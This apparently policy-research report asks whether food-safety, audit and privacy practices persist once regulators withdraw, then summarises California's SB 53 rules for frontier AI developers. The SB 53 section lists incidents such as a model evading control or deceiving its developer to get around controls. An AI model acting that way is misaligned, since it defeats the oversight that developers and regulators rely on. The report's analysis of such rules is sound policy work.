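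## Whether buyers and lenders replace the regulator in food safety and auditing

A regulator's withdrawal matters less if another party can make a firm keep the practice. Such an outside enforcer might be a grocer that turns away a delivery or a bank that refuses a loan, and its demands count as outside pressure in the compliance inequality. Food safety and auditing are good places to look for this pressure because many food companies sell to powerful buyers and many small companies borrow from banks.

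### Japan's tests on young cattle

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle, and people can catch a fatal form of it from infected beef. Japan found its first case in September 2001 and began testing all cattle slaughtered for food that October. In March 2005 a government panel concluded that exempting cattle aged 20 months or younger would not significantly increase the risk to consumers, according to The Cattle Site's *Easing testing for BSE* (2005). The government dropped the requirement for those animals that August.

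No local government stopped testing the youngest cattle for mad cow disease. Local governments employ the vets who inspect Japan's slaughterhouses, so they could decide whether to continue, and most decided in advance. The Japan Times' *Most prefectures to continue blanket testing for mad cow* (2004) reported a survey in which 25 of the 47 prefectures planned to continue and 21 more were undecided but likely to follow. For the youngest cattle, the share of the gain kept was therefore 1 for nearly eight years, until it fell to 0 across the whole country on 1 July 2013.

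Experts saw little safety value in these tests. Aichi Prefecture's *牛の BSE 全頭検査の見直しについて*, a notice explaining why the prefecture stopped testing, credits the safety of beef to a ban on feeding cattle-derived meal to cattle and to the removal of the parts where the infectious protein collects, such as the spinal cord. The slaughterhouse tests only checked that the feed ban was working. Hideaki Karaki of the University of Tokyo argued that there was no evidence the tests could detect the disease in cattle under four years old. His remarks come from a newspaper debate summarised by USMEF, a trade body for American meat exporters, which wanted Japan to relax its rules. In the same debate, the governor of Hokkaido defended the tests because they gave consumers peace of mind, and the vice-chair of a consumer group thought 2,000 yen an animal (about $20) was a reasonable price.

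At a public meeting in May 2013, an official from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare explained why testing persisted. Local governments feared that if tested and untested beef were sold side by side, consumers would worry and the untested beef would sell badly. The fear makes sense given the costs. The central government had spent about 20 billion yen on kits for 14 million tests, or roughly 1,400 yen an animal. If an animal sells for 300,000 yen, a half-percent discount on untested beef costs the farmer more than the price of the kit.

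Competition therefore had the opposite effect from the one in the valve example, where buyers noticed only the price and each plant that stopped testing made it harder for the others to continue. Japanese beef buyers might also have noticed a missing test, so each local government that kept testing made it riskier for the others to stop.

The central government paid for the local governments' test kits for the first three years, then withdrew the subsidy for the youngest cattle in August 2008. All 77 inspection stations still planned to continue testing, according to The Dairy Site's *Local Japanese Agencies Continue BSE Testing Alone*. The five years after the subsidy ended are therefore better evidence of persistence than the three before.

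The same fear of mixed beef explains why testing ended everywhere at once. The official said that if a few local governments had kept testing, the rest would probably have felt obliged to continue. Many wanted to stop and asked the ministry to coordinate them. In April 2013 the health and agriculture ministries asked all local governments to stop together in July, when the legal testing age would rise to over 48 months. Kumamoto Prefecture's *BSE（牛海綿状脳症）全頭検査の見直しについて* (2013) gives this request, the expert assessments, and the support of consumers and producers as its three reasons for stopping. The Japan Times' *Blanket tests for mad cow disease will end Sunday* (2013) reported that Chiba was the last prefecture to agree, on 28 June.

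Cost was probably also a factor. The subsidy that ended in 2008 was worth about 200 million yen a year, according to FarmingUK. Based on figures in The Japan Times' *BSE tests on 48 month cattle to end* (2013), the 2013 change exempted nearly a million of the 1.18 million cattle slaughtered each year, and the central government stopped paying for their tests on the same day. Test kits for that many animals would have cost local governments about 1.4 billion yen a year, seven times as much as before.

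Buyers never had to demand a test, because local governments acted on what they expected consumers to think. Taxpayers bore much of the cost, and a private firm paying for its own tests might have stopped sooner. Still, a practice can clearly persist for years because it reassures outsiders, even if it does little for safety.

### Grocers and the postponed traceability rule

American grocers have made more explicit demands. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote a rule requiring firms to keep detailed records on certain high-risk foods, so that investigators can quickly trace a contaminated batch to its source. Firms originally had until 20 January 2026 to comply. The FDA proposed a 30-month delay, and Congress then told it not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028, according to the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*.

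Several of the biggest retailers went ahead regardless. The Shelby Report (2025) found that Walmart required suppliers to send the records electronically with their shipping notices well before the federal deadline, and Kroger required traceability for every food entering its facilities. Both demanded more than the rule, which covers only a list of risky foods. *Beyond FSMA 204*, a blog post by the food-safety certifier AIB International, says Albertsons, Target, Sam's Club and the distributor KeHE also want records for all foods. It adds that Aldi, H-E-B, Meijer, Publix and Wegmans are reportedly asking suppliers to comply before the federal deadline.

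An executive quoted in Abasto's *Food Traceability Push Accelerates Ahead of FSMA 204 Deadline* said that 70 to 80 retailers and wholesalers were setting their own deadlines, and that these deadlines, rather than FDA enforcement, were "dictating supplier timelines". Food Dive attributes a similar count to ReposiTrak, which sells traceability services and so has an interest in making the matter sound urgent, so the named retailers are better evidence than the totals.

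The grocers' own trade associations had welcomed the delay, citing the rule's complexity and its burden on supply chains, according to The Food Institute's *FDA Delays Food Traceability Rule, Industry Rejoices*. A retailer can welcome the delay and still want records from its suppliers. Under the federal rule, it must keep records too and could face penalties for mistakes, whereas its own policy puts much of the work on suppliers and lets it grant exceptions. The retailer also benefits from the records. When a supplier recalls one batch of lettuce, a grocer that knows which boxes came from that batch can leave the rest on the shelf.

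Large grocers can keep suppliers working towards a practice while the government waits to require it. But the rule is due to apply in 2028, so everyone is preparing for a known date, and the retailers might ask for less if Congress repealed the rule. A retailer's demand also doesn't prove that suppliers meet it, and a farm that sells only to local restaurants may never receive the demand.

### Salmonella in ground beef after *Supreme Beef*

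A court ruling in 2001 weakened an American food-safety standard that was already in force. The Department of Agriculture had limited how often Salmonella could turn up in samples of a plant's ground beef. In 1999 a grinding company called Supreme Beef Processors was heading for its third failed set of tests, and the department gave notice that it intended to suspend inspection at the plant (the Fifth Circuit's *Supreme Beef Processors v DOA*). Suspension would have shut the plant down, because a plant can't legally sell meat across state lines without federal inspection. In December 2001 the appeals court upheld a ruling that the department had no authority to close a plant for repeatedly failing these tests (Frontline's *Supreme Beef v. USDA*).

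The department kept its other powers. It continued testing and promised an in-depth review of any plant that failed two sets of samples, according to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*. Plants no longer faced the heaviest penalty but still had inspectors on site, so the change was much smaller than a repeal.

Contamination doesn't seem to have soared. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) stopped testing beef carcasses for Salmonella in 2011 because fewer than 1% were positive. But ground beef kept causing outbreaks, and in 2019 the agency proposed a stricter standard. In a supporting analysis, FSIS (2020) considered a limit of 2 positives in 48 samples, or about 4%. Supreme Beef had claimed to satisfy the old standard with a rate of 7.5%. About four of 24 large plants (17%) would have missed the stricter limit, so most large plants were doing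 better than the old standard required, even though the department could no longer close them for failing it. A general collapse in hygiene is therefore unlikely, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether hygiene would have been better still if the threat of closure had remained.

The Agricultural Marketing Service (AMS), another branch of the department and a large buyer of ground beef for school lunches, set its own tougher standard, accepting no positive Salmonella result in its samples. Government economists found significantly less Salmonella in this beef than in beef on the commercial market (*Ground beef in school lunches meet stricter microbial standards than in stores*, Food Safety News, 2014). They also found that active suppliers had better food-safety records than inactive ones. Some of that difference may be due to selection, since a plant with dirty equipment has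 little reason to bid for a contract it expects to lose money on.

AMS evidently still needs to test what its contractors produce, even when they have been meeting its standard for years. Between October 2024 and March 2025, 27 of their 2,509 sub-lots tested positive, and 25 of those came from a single contractor.

A buyer's standard also applies only to what that buyer purchases. Salmonella doesn't generally make raw ground beef illegal to sell in the United States, so a plant may be able to sell a rejected lot to a less demanding customer. In that case, schoolchildren get cleaner beef, but the plant's overall output is no cleaner. A regulator's limit applies to everyone's beef, and AMS has no reason to extend its standard to beef it doesn't buy.

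### Hygiene ratings on restaurant doors

Diners are much weaker enforcers than Walmart or a school-lunch programme, because each one buys very little and none of them can inspect the kitchen. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, local food-safety officers inspect businesses and rate each one from 0 to 5. Wales has required businesses to display the rating since 2013 and Northern Ireland since 2016, while display is optional in England. The inspections and ratings are otherwise much the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of mandatory display fairly well, although neither Wales nor Northern Ireland has repealed the requirement.

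The Food Standards Agency sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses in late 2025. They found a rating sticker at 95% of those in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England, where display is voluntary. The English figure varies greatly with the rating.

| Hygiene rating | English businesses visited | Displaying a sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 303 | 81% |
| 4 | 88 | 51% |
| 3 | 37 | 29% |
| 0 to 2 | 20 | 5% (one business) |

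In Wales the display rate hardly varied with the rating, and 16 of the 19 businesses rated 2 or lower displayed a sticker. The poor performers, which customers most need to know about, are the ones that don't display their ratings when they have a choice.

A second set of visits covered 413 English businesses with low ratings (0 to 2). Of these, 71 displayed a sticker, and only one sticker was valid. More than three-quarters of the stickers showed a 4 or a 5, mostly left over from an earlier inspection. Customers could have looked up the current rating on the agency's website, but the old stickers suggest that owners didn't expect many to do so.

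Half of the English businesses rated 4 don't display their sticker, so going without one evidently does them little harm. In theory, customers could force everyone to disclose by assuming the worst about any restaurant without a sticker. Restaurants rated 4 would then display theirs to avoid being taken for a 3, those rated 3 would follow, and only the very worst would have nothing to gain.

In England, the share of businesses displaying their food hygiene rating rose from 55% in 2017 to 72% in 2024 without any law requiring it. Display rose faster under a legal requirement in Northern Ireland, where the share of businesses with a rating visible from outside went from 48% in 2016 to 82% in 2017, according to IFST's *Display of food hygiene ratings in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*. But the requirement has little effect beyond what it covers. Only 8% of Welsh businesses with a website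 displayed their rating on it, about the same as in England, because the Welsh law covers premises and not websites.

In a telephone survey, 86% of English businesses said they displayed their rating, 16 points more than the shoppers found. The same proportion thought compulsory display would be good. Both figures support the earlier doubts about Washington's ergonomics surveys and about firms' claims to favour a rule.

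If Wales repealed its display duty, the overall display rate might fall only moderately while most of the useful information disappeared. Any measure of persistence that counts firms equally would not show that loss.

### Small British companies released from the audit

The best figures on outside enforcers come from accounting. From 1967 every limited company in Britain had to have an independent accountant audit its yearly accounts, until the government exempted very small companies in 1994. In January 2004 it extended the exemption to private companies that met two of three limits: sales up to £5.6 million, assets up to £2.8 million and no more than 50 employees. Exempt companies still had to file accounts publicly. Audits also resemble outside review of AI developers more than any of the food practices do, because an independent party examines the firm and reports to people who can't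 examine it themselves.

Dedman, Kausar and Lennox (2013), in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, followed 6,274 companies that became exempt that year. In 2004, 71% of them kept the audit, falling to 60% in 2005 and 52% in 2006. The number of companies in the data also fell, to 3,706 by 2006, so changes in the sample may account for part of the decline, but the decline is large enough that most of it is probably real. Dedman and colleagues suggest that some companies learned late that they could stop, or had to renegotiate their bank agreements first. A survey taken only in 2004 would have badly overestimated how many companies continued to be audited.

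Nobody knows how many of the British companies would have bought an audit without the original law, so the share of the gain they kept is uncertain. Among 186 private companies surveyed in Australia before a 1998 law made audits compulsory for the larger ones, 46% had an external audit. If the British baseline was also 46%, companies had kept only about 10% of the gain by 2006. If it was 20%, they had kept 40%. The 52% figure is therefore compatible with the compliance inequality's prediction that firms eventually return to roughly what they would have done anyway.

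The companies that kept the audit were the ones where outsiders had the most reason to want it. They were larger, with more shareholders and directors, and 28% had a subsidiary, compared with 12% of observations without an audit. They were also more likely to issue new shares in the following year. Their profits in 2003 had been lower, at 7.3% of assets against 11.9%. Perhaps they kept the audit because a struggling company has more need to reassure its suppliers and bank.

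The evidence on lenders is mixed. When Canada exempted larger private companies from audits in 1994, 73% of the 204 finance chiefs in one survey said that their company had kept the audit in the first year. The most important reason was that lenders required it. This pressure didn't depend on public disclosure, since Canadian companies no longer had to publish accounts and a bank can ask for audited accounts before it lends. Yet in the British data, companies with an audit had barely more debt than those without (21.7% of assets against 20.9%). Dedman and colleagues suggest that some banks don't need the audit because they know a small borrower well or take the director's own property as security.

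Credit ratings show more directly what outsiders thought. Lennox and Pittman's *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* covers 5,139 British companies over the same change. Lennox gives the main figures in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an ISCA article for accountants in Singapore. In 2004, 3,440 of the companies (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it. Ratings rose for those that kept it and fell for those that dropped it, after allowing for changes in the economy and in the companies.

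The rise is surprising because these companies had an audit in both years and their accounts were no more reliable than before. Lennox and Pittman argue that outsiders learned something from the choice to be audited. When the law required every company to have an audit, having one revealed nothing about a company's attitude. Once audits were optional, a company that still paid for one appeared to have less to hide. Lifting a requirement can therefore increase the private benefit of the practice for firms that continue it, provided outsiders can see which ones do. The fall at the other companies is harder to interpret because they lost both the assurance of the audit and the good signal.

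Companies that later kept the audit had paid an average of £5,680 for it in 2003, compared with £4,270 for those that dropped it, which fits this account. The gap remained after allowing for the size of the company and of its audit firm, which suggests that some companies had bought as little auditing as they could even while the law required it. The audits that companies dropped were therefore probably worth less than the ones they kept.

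But a better credit rating is worth little to a company that doesn't plan to borrow. Nearly half of the companies had given up their audits by 2006, even though the average audit cost about £5,100, a quarter of one percent of average sales.

### When an outside enforcer is enough

A buyer or lender can keep a safety practice going if it has power over the firm, can check what the firm does, and would itself suffer from the harm. It has power if the firm would lose something important by refusing. Walmart has this power over a food supplier, and a bank has it over a company that needs a loan, but not over one that is financing itself. Many small buyers can also have power if they all react to the same visible fact, as Japanese local governments feared. English diners could have the same power but mostly don't use it.

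Buyers and lenders can check a practice most easily when it leaves something to inspect, such as a shipping record or an auditor's signed report. Someone has to pay for the checking, and public inspectors often do more of it than it seems. A restaurant can advertise a hygiene rating of 5 only because an official visited the kitchen. A repeal that ends inspections or disclosure can therefore make it harder for buyers to take over from the regulator.

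The last condition explains why no buyer or lender insisted on some of the practices in earlier cases. A grocer that sells contaminated lettuce faces sick customers and a recall, and a lender given false accounts may lose the money it lent. Most people who buy electricity or new houses don't breathe the power plant's smog or strain their backs on the building site, so they had little reason to insist on running the pollution controls or providing better equipment. Whether a practice persists depends on what buyers believe about the harm, so they may keep one that reassures them, as they did for years with the cattle tests despite little evidence for them, while neglecting others that work.

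Even a buyer that meets all three conditions will demand only as much safety as serves its own interests. Creditors, employees and tax authorities all use audited accounts without paying for the audit, and a company deciding whether to buy an audit has no reason to consider most of the benefits to them.

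## What firms did under privacy rules that were withdrawn or weakly enforced

Few people can see where a website or internet provider sends their data, so customers put less pressure on these firms than a grocer puts on its suppliers. Privacy therefore depends more on regulators, who have often been slow to act. For two and a half years after the European Union's main privacy law took effect, no regulator used it to fine a website over tracking cookies. In the United States, Congress cancelled privacy rules for broadband providers, which had offered voluntary promises as an alternative. After an EU court struck down a data-transfer programme in 2020, American regulators still held thousands of firms to the public promises they had made under it.

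### Websites cut their vendors, then added more

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to limit the personal data they process. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a firm's global yearly revenue. Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or supply videos and fonts. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor and often passes on an identifier, which the law treats as personal data. A site can reduce its legal risk by dropping vendors, getting visitors' consent before their browsers contact any, or both.

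Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors on 27,303 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Their software opened each home page as if from France and recorded every outside company that the browser contacted. It visited each site once in the two days before the deadline and 13 more times by early December. It never clicked a consent button, so it recorded the vendors that sites contacted without permission. They then compared each site's vendors over time.

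The average number of vendors per site fell roughly 15% within a week, from 14.5 to 12.4, but was back at its old level by December. The last column of the table gives the share of the gain kept, which here means the share of these cuts that lasted, although in this case the rule stayed in force throughout.

| Type of vendor | Average per site before | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks | Share of the cut kept |
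|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 14.54 | −14.4% | +0.3% | −0.02 |
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24.1% | −6.3% | 0.26 |
| Hosting (including video and fonts) | 1.78 | −9.7% | +5.0% | −0.52 |
| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −10.9% | −1.6% | 0.15 |
| Social media | 0.79 | −11.5% | −3.2% | 0.28 |

Websites had known about the deadline for two years, but they made about three-quarters of the cut in vendors within days of it. A site could remove a vendor by deleting some code, and could put it back just as easily. Because removal was so quick, sites had no reason to start early, unlike Washington's employers, who needed time to redesign jobs.

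The figure for all vendors probably understates how much of the cut lasted. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline, and if that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December. It had 14.6, which suggests sites kept about a fifth of the cut. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because the law also covers foreign sites that serve Europeans. They trust their first-week figures far more than those for December.

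Sites maintained more of their vendor cuts in advertising, the category regulators had criticised most, than in other categories. Even in advertising, they had dropped the vendors they could most easily do without. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

### Why the vendors came back

Consent tools seem to explain little of the rebound, though asking for consent could have let sites restore their vendors lawfully. The share of sites with a tool that shows a cookie notice or asks for consent rose from 9.5% before the deadline to 17.1% in December. Johnson and colleagues estimated that a site with such a tool used only about 0.55 more vendors. Another 4.9% of sites adopted one during the rebound, so the tools would account for an increase of only 0.03 vendors per site, or 1.4% of the rebound. Most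 of the tools also didn't ask for valid consent. The law requires visitors to opt in, but the usual notice offered an "OK" button and hid the way to refuse behind another menu.

Most of the rebound came from sites connecting to vendors they hadn't used before. Only a third of the connections that sites had broken by the first week were back by December. A survey asking sites whether they had restored dropped vendors would therefore have found that most hadn't, even though visitors' browsers were contacting as many companies as before. Continued growth at the old rate would account for about a fifth of the rebound.

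Johnson and colleagues also suspected that websites stopped worrying about fines. EU regulators issued few in 2018 and none in this industry, and 21 of 30 national authorities later said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Many sites let vendors load before the visitor agreed to anything. The Irish and Dutch regulators said this broke the law, but it was still widespread in 2019. A site doing what nearly every other site did could reasonably expect an understaffed regulator to pursue someone else.

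Strict compliance was also expensive. Advertisements sell for about half as much when the buyer can't identify the visitor. A site that earned all its money from advertising to Europeans might lose close to half its revenue if it stopped identifying visitors, while the maximum fine was 4% of revenue. Such a site would have saved money by continuing to identify them even if it were fined every year, unless the regulator could also make it stop.

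Sites' responses to the deadline fit this reasoning. Those with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with a large share. Both kinds risked a fine based on their worldwide revenue, but a site with few European visitors gave up little by treating them cautiously. Sites also used fewer vendors when searches for GDPR news were more frequent, perhaps because publicity made complaints seem more likely. Search frequency is a rough measure, since searches peaked at the deadline and declined over the same months in which vendor use recovered.

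Other studies had mixed results. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that apps on the British version of Google's store contained about as many trackers after the law as before, so there was hardly any reduction to maintain. *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018) counted the distinct third-party companies across all its sites, once before the deadline and six times after it, and found that the number kept falling. That total can fall even while the average site adds vendors, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the rebound. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found fewer connections to vendors, especially those involving personal data. But it observed the sites as an American visitor would, and the law doesn't protect Americans at home, so it is less direct evidence of how sites treated Europeans.

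### When the fines came

In December 2020 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over their cookies. According to Johnson and colleagues, these were the first GDPR penalties on websites for such practices. CNIL also gave websites until spring 2021 to comply with its cookie rules. Johnson and colleagues scanned sites again around that deadline and around the advertising industry's autumn 2020 launch of a revised consent system, and found that vendor use fell both times.

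Neither fall shows the effect of a fine on its own. The first came before the French penalties, and the second could reflect the penalties, the deadline or the publicity around both. Together they suggest that website operators still cared about the law and would cut their vendors again when they thought a regulator might act. The studies of workplace inspections suggest a similar pattern, but most of the websites' first cut disappeared in about six months, much sooner than the effect of an inspection wore off, perhaps because websites change so often.

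*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) also links the law's effects to enforcement. Across 6,387 websites, the law reduced weekly visits by about 5% after three months and 10% after 18 months, and the decline deepened with enforcement, not with the compliance deadline. This evidence is weaker because it concerns visitors' behavior, and visits can fall without a site handling data more carefully.

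### Broadband providers' own principles

An internet provider carries all of its customers' traffic and knows who they are. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, adopted rules that would have required providers to get customers' opt-in consent before using or sharing sensitive information, including their browsing history. Congress cancelled the rules in 2017, before the consent requirements took effect.

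Early that year, leading providers and their trade associations had published voluntary principles in which they promised to explain what they did with data, to seek opt-in consent for information that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, considered sensitive, and to let customers opt out of other uses in third-party marketing. The FTC's category was narrower than the FCC's and didn't generally include browsing history. A provider could therefore keep the opt-in promise and still do much of what the rules would have restricted.

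In August 2019 the FTC ordered six large internet providers, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, to explain how they used customers' data. The FTC's *A Look At What ISPs Know About You* (2021) reports that two providers used browsing information to target advertisements and a third reserved the right to. At least three combined personal details with app use or browsing data for advertising. Many sorted customers into groups that could reveal their race, religion, politics or sexual orientation, and a significant number shared customers' real-time location with other companies.

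Several providers told customers that they wouldn't sell customer data. This could be literally true even if a provider used the data to place other firms' advertisements itself, or passed the data to an affiliate. Three providers reserved the right to share data with their parent companies and affiliates. Many also offered privacy choices that the FTC's staff called "illusory", because confusing screens nudged people towards sharing more.

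The voluntary principles may have had some effect. The report doesn't describe the other three providers as using browsing data in advertising, one of the main practices the cancelled rules would have restricted. Those three might have been following the principles, or they might have expected to earn little from the data, since encryption now hides much of what customers read. We can't calculate what share of the rules' benefit remained after they were cancelled, because the consent rules never took effect and nobody knows how well providers would have obeyed them.

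The FTC didn't identify which provider did what, because the law protects companies' commercial secrets, so customers couldn't use the report to tell which provider was worst. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, argued that authority over providers should return to the FCC, according to The Record's *FTC Chair*. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers about privacy, but according to Archick and Fefer's *U.S.-EU Privacy Shield and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2021), it has no mandate to enforce broad online privacy protections. Its power over a company therefore depends heavily on what that company has chosen to say about privacy.

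### Privacy Shield after the court struck it down

American firms made much more specific promises under Privacy Shield, a programme that began in August 2016. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. Privacy Shield let an American firm receive European data if it publicly committed to seven principles, including telling people how it used their data, keeping the data secure and giving people a way to complain. The firm had to renew its certification with the US Department of Commerce every year. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC could penalise a member that broke its commitments.

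On 16 July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the programme, objecting to the breadth of American surveillance law and Europeans' lack of legal redress against it. The decision therefore had little to do with how the firms behaved. Certification stopped being a lawful basis for transferring data that day, with no grace period, so the main reward for following the principles disappeared.

Most firms stayed in the Privacy Shield programme after the ruling. It had 5,380 participants at the time of the ruling and 4,166 in June 2021, according to Archick and Fefer. No firm could be certified before the programme existed, so all participation counts as a gain, and about 77% of that gain remained after eleven months. BBB National Programs, which sells services to participants, reports in *Schrems II* (2020) that a few firms joined after the ruling, so the share of original members that stayed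 must be slightly lower.

The US government gave firms one reason to keep their Privacy Shield promises after the ruling by continuing to treat them as binding. The Department of Commerce kept running the programme and announced that participants still had to meet their obligations. On 5 August 2020 the FTC indicated that it would continue to enforce the promises firms had made when they certified, according to *European Authorities and FTC Provide Further Guidance on Privacy Shield* (2020).

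Under American consumer law, a firm's public promise can remain enforceable after the rule that prompted it has gone. A firm that advertises its certification is telling consumers how it treats their data. Mondaq's *Warning Shields Are Down* warned companies that if they then ignore the principles, the statement may be a deceptive trade practice. The FTC can bring such a case whether or not a European court approves of the programme, because it only needs to show that the firm misled people.

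Unlike an ordinary rule, this duty binds only firms that made the promise, and only to what they promised. A firm can also withdraw the promise, at least for data it collects later. Staying in Privacy Shield meant renewing the certification every year and paying a fee, according to Hunton's *Department of Commerce Publishes FAQs Regarding Impact of Schrems II Decision*. Leaving saved less than it seemed, because a firm that left had to answer a questionnaire and then confirm every year that it still protected the data it had already received (Mondaq's *How to Rise from the Privacy Shield Ashes*).

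Customers could hold firms to the principles as well. Some contracts required a supplier to follow Privacy Shield, and the ruling didn't automatically cancel those clauses, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out in *What Privacy Shield organizations should do in the wake of Schrems II*. IAPP's *Is Privacy Shield really gone* argues that the principles still helped firms meet their other duties under the GDPR and similar laws elsewhere, and might count as extra safeguards for transfers made by other means. IAPP's members earn their living from privacy compliance, but the point about the GDPR is sound. It also makes Privacy Shield weaker evidence that practices persist, because many of these firms would have had to protect European data in much the same way whether or not they remained certified.

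They also expected a replacement. On 10 August 2020, less than a month after the ruling, the United States and the EU said they would discuss an improved version of Privacy Shield. Privacy Shield had itself replaced an earlier programme, Safe Harbor, which the same court struck down in 2015. IAPP suggested that a new agreement could be ready by the end of 2021. The two sides reached a political agreement in March 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-EU Trans-Atlantic Data Privacy Framework*, 2022), and the replacement, the Data Privacy Framework, began in July 2023.

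These reasons all operated at once, so the figures can't show how much the threat of FTC action mattered. Being on the list also doesn't prove that a firm followed the principles. By June 2020 the FTC had acted against dozens of companies for misrepresenting their participation. A regulator can often detect this by comparing a company's website with the official list, but checking whether a firm limits its use of data is much harder. In 2019 European reviewers had complained of a "lack of oversight in substance". In the first year of the replacement programme, the Department of Commerce relied mainly on web searches and found no breaches of the principles, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). BBB National Programs, which handles complaints for many members, received 87 complaints from Europeans that year and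 found two eligible.

Firms that left the list may have kept protecting data. Many switched to standard contractual clauses, which are EU-approved contract terms that impose their own safeguards, and others left the European market. About three-quarters of the participants in 2020 were small or medium-sized firms, for which the alternatives could be expensive. Some probably stayed because they had no better option.

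The number of firms that stayed certified fell over time. Firms that had kept their certification moved automatically into the replacement when it began, but by July 2024 the replacement had only a little over 2,800 members, including any newcomers. At most about 52% of the original 5,380 firms were therefore still certified, even though certification had been legally useful again for a year. British companies had also given up their audits gradually.

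Firms that kept their Privacy Shield certification while waiting for a new agreement gained little from it. They could use the new programme as soon as it opened, but newcomers could apply from 17 July 2023, about a week later, according to Hogan Lovells' *Operational update on EU-U.S. DPF implementation and transition for Privacy Shield participants* (2023). A firm that had let its certification lapse in 2020 but kept its privacy staff and procedures could have rejoined quickly. The expectation of a new agreement was therefore a better reason to keep those staff and procedures than to keep paying for certification.

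## The laws behind frontier AI safety frameworks and how they could fall away

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, much as American regulators held Privacy Shield's members to their promises. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). It lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has its own rules for the same companies. Members of Congress have proposed overriding the state laws.

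### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Many of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

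A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

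Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

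Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. A harmless incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

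The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. California's general whistleblower law still covers the rest.

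A large developer that breaks the publishing or reporting rules, makes a false statement about its risks or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has to report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

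Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A large developer that considered just the fine would follow only the rules that cost it little. The reputational damage from a state lawsuit probably matters more than the fine.

### Rules that developers write themselves

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The act therefore requires some practices directly and others only if a developer has promised them.

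| Practice | What SB 53 requires of a large developer |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Required directly |
| Publishing a report on each new model | Required directly |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Required directly |
| An anonymous channel for staff who work on these risks | Required directly |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The framework must describe the approach, but the developer chooses the tests and thresholds |
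| Adding safeguards at a threshold | The developer must do what its framework promises |
| Halting development or deployment | Required only if the framework promises it |
| Outside evaluation | The framework must describe the approach, and reports must state how far outsiders took part, which could be not at all |
| Securing model weights | The developer must follow the practices it describes |

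Most of the practices that directly reduce risk are in the lower half of the table. Even while the law remains in force, a developer can lawfully drop one of them by changing its framework and publishing a justification. Privacy Shield gave firms less freedom, because every member had to promise to follow the same seven principles.

The act may also encourage vague promises, because it penalises a developer for breaking a strict commitment but not for making a weak one. OpenAI, for example, says it "may" seek advice from independent experts, a commitment it can hardly break. Publishing the frameworks is meant to limit this, since critics can compare them and see when a developer weakens its own. But developers can redact trade secrets and security details, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company ran the tests it described.

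California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already writing, using and publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore probably did less to increase the number of frameworks than to make them more consistent and to strengthen the consequences of ignoring them.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

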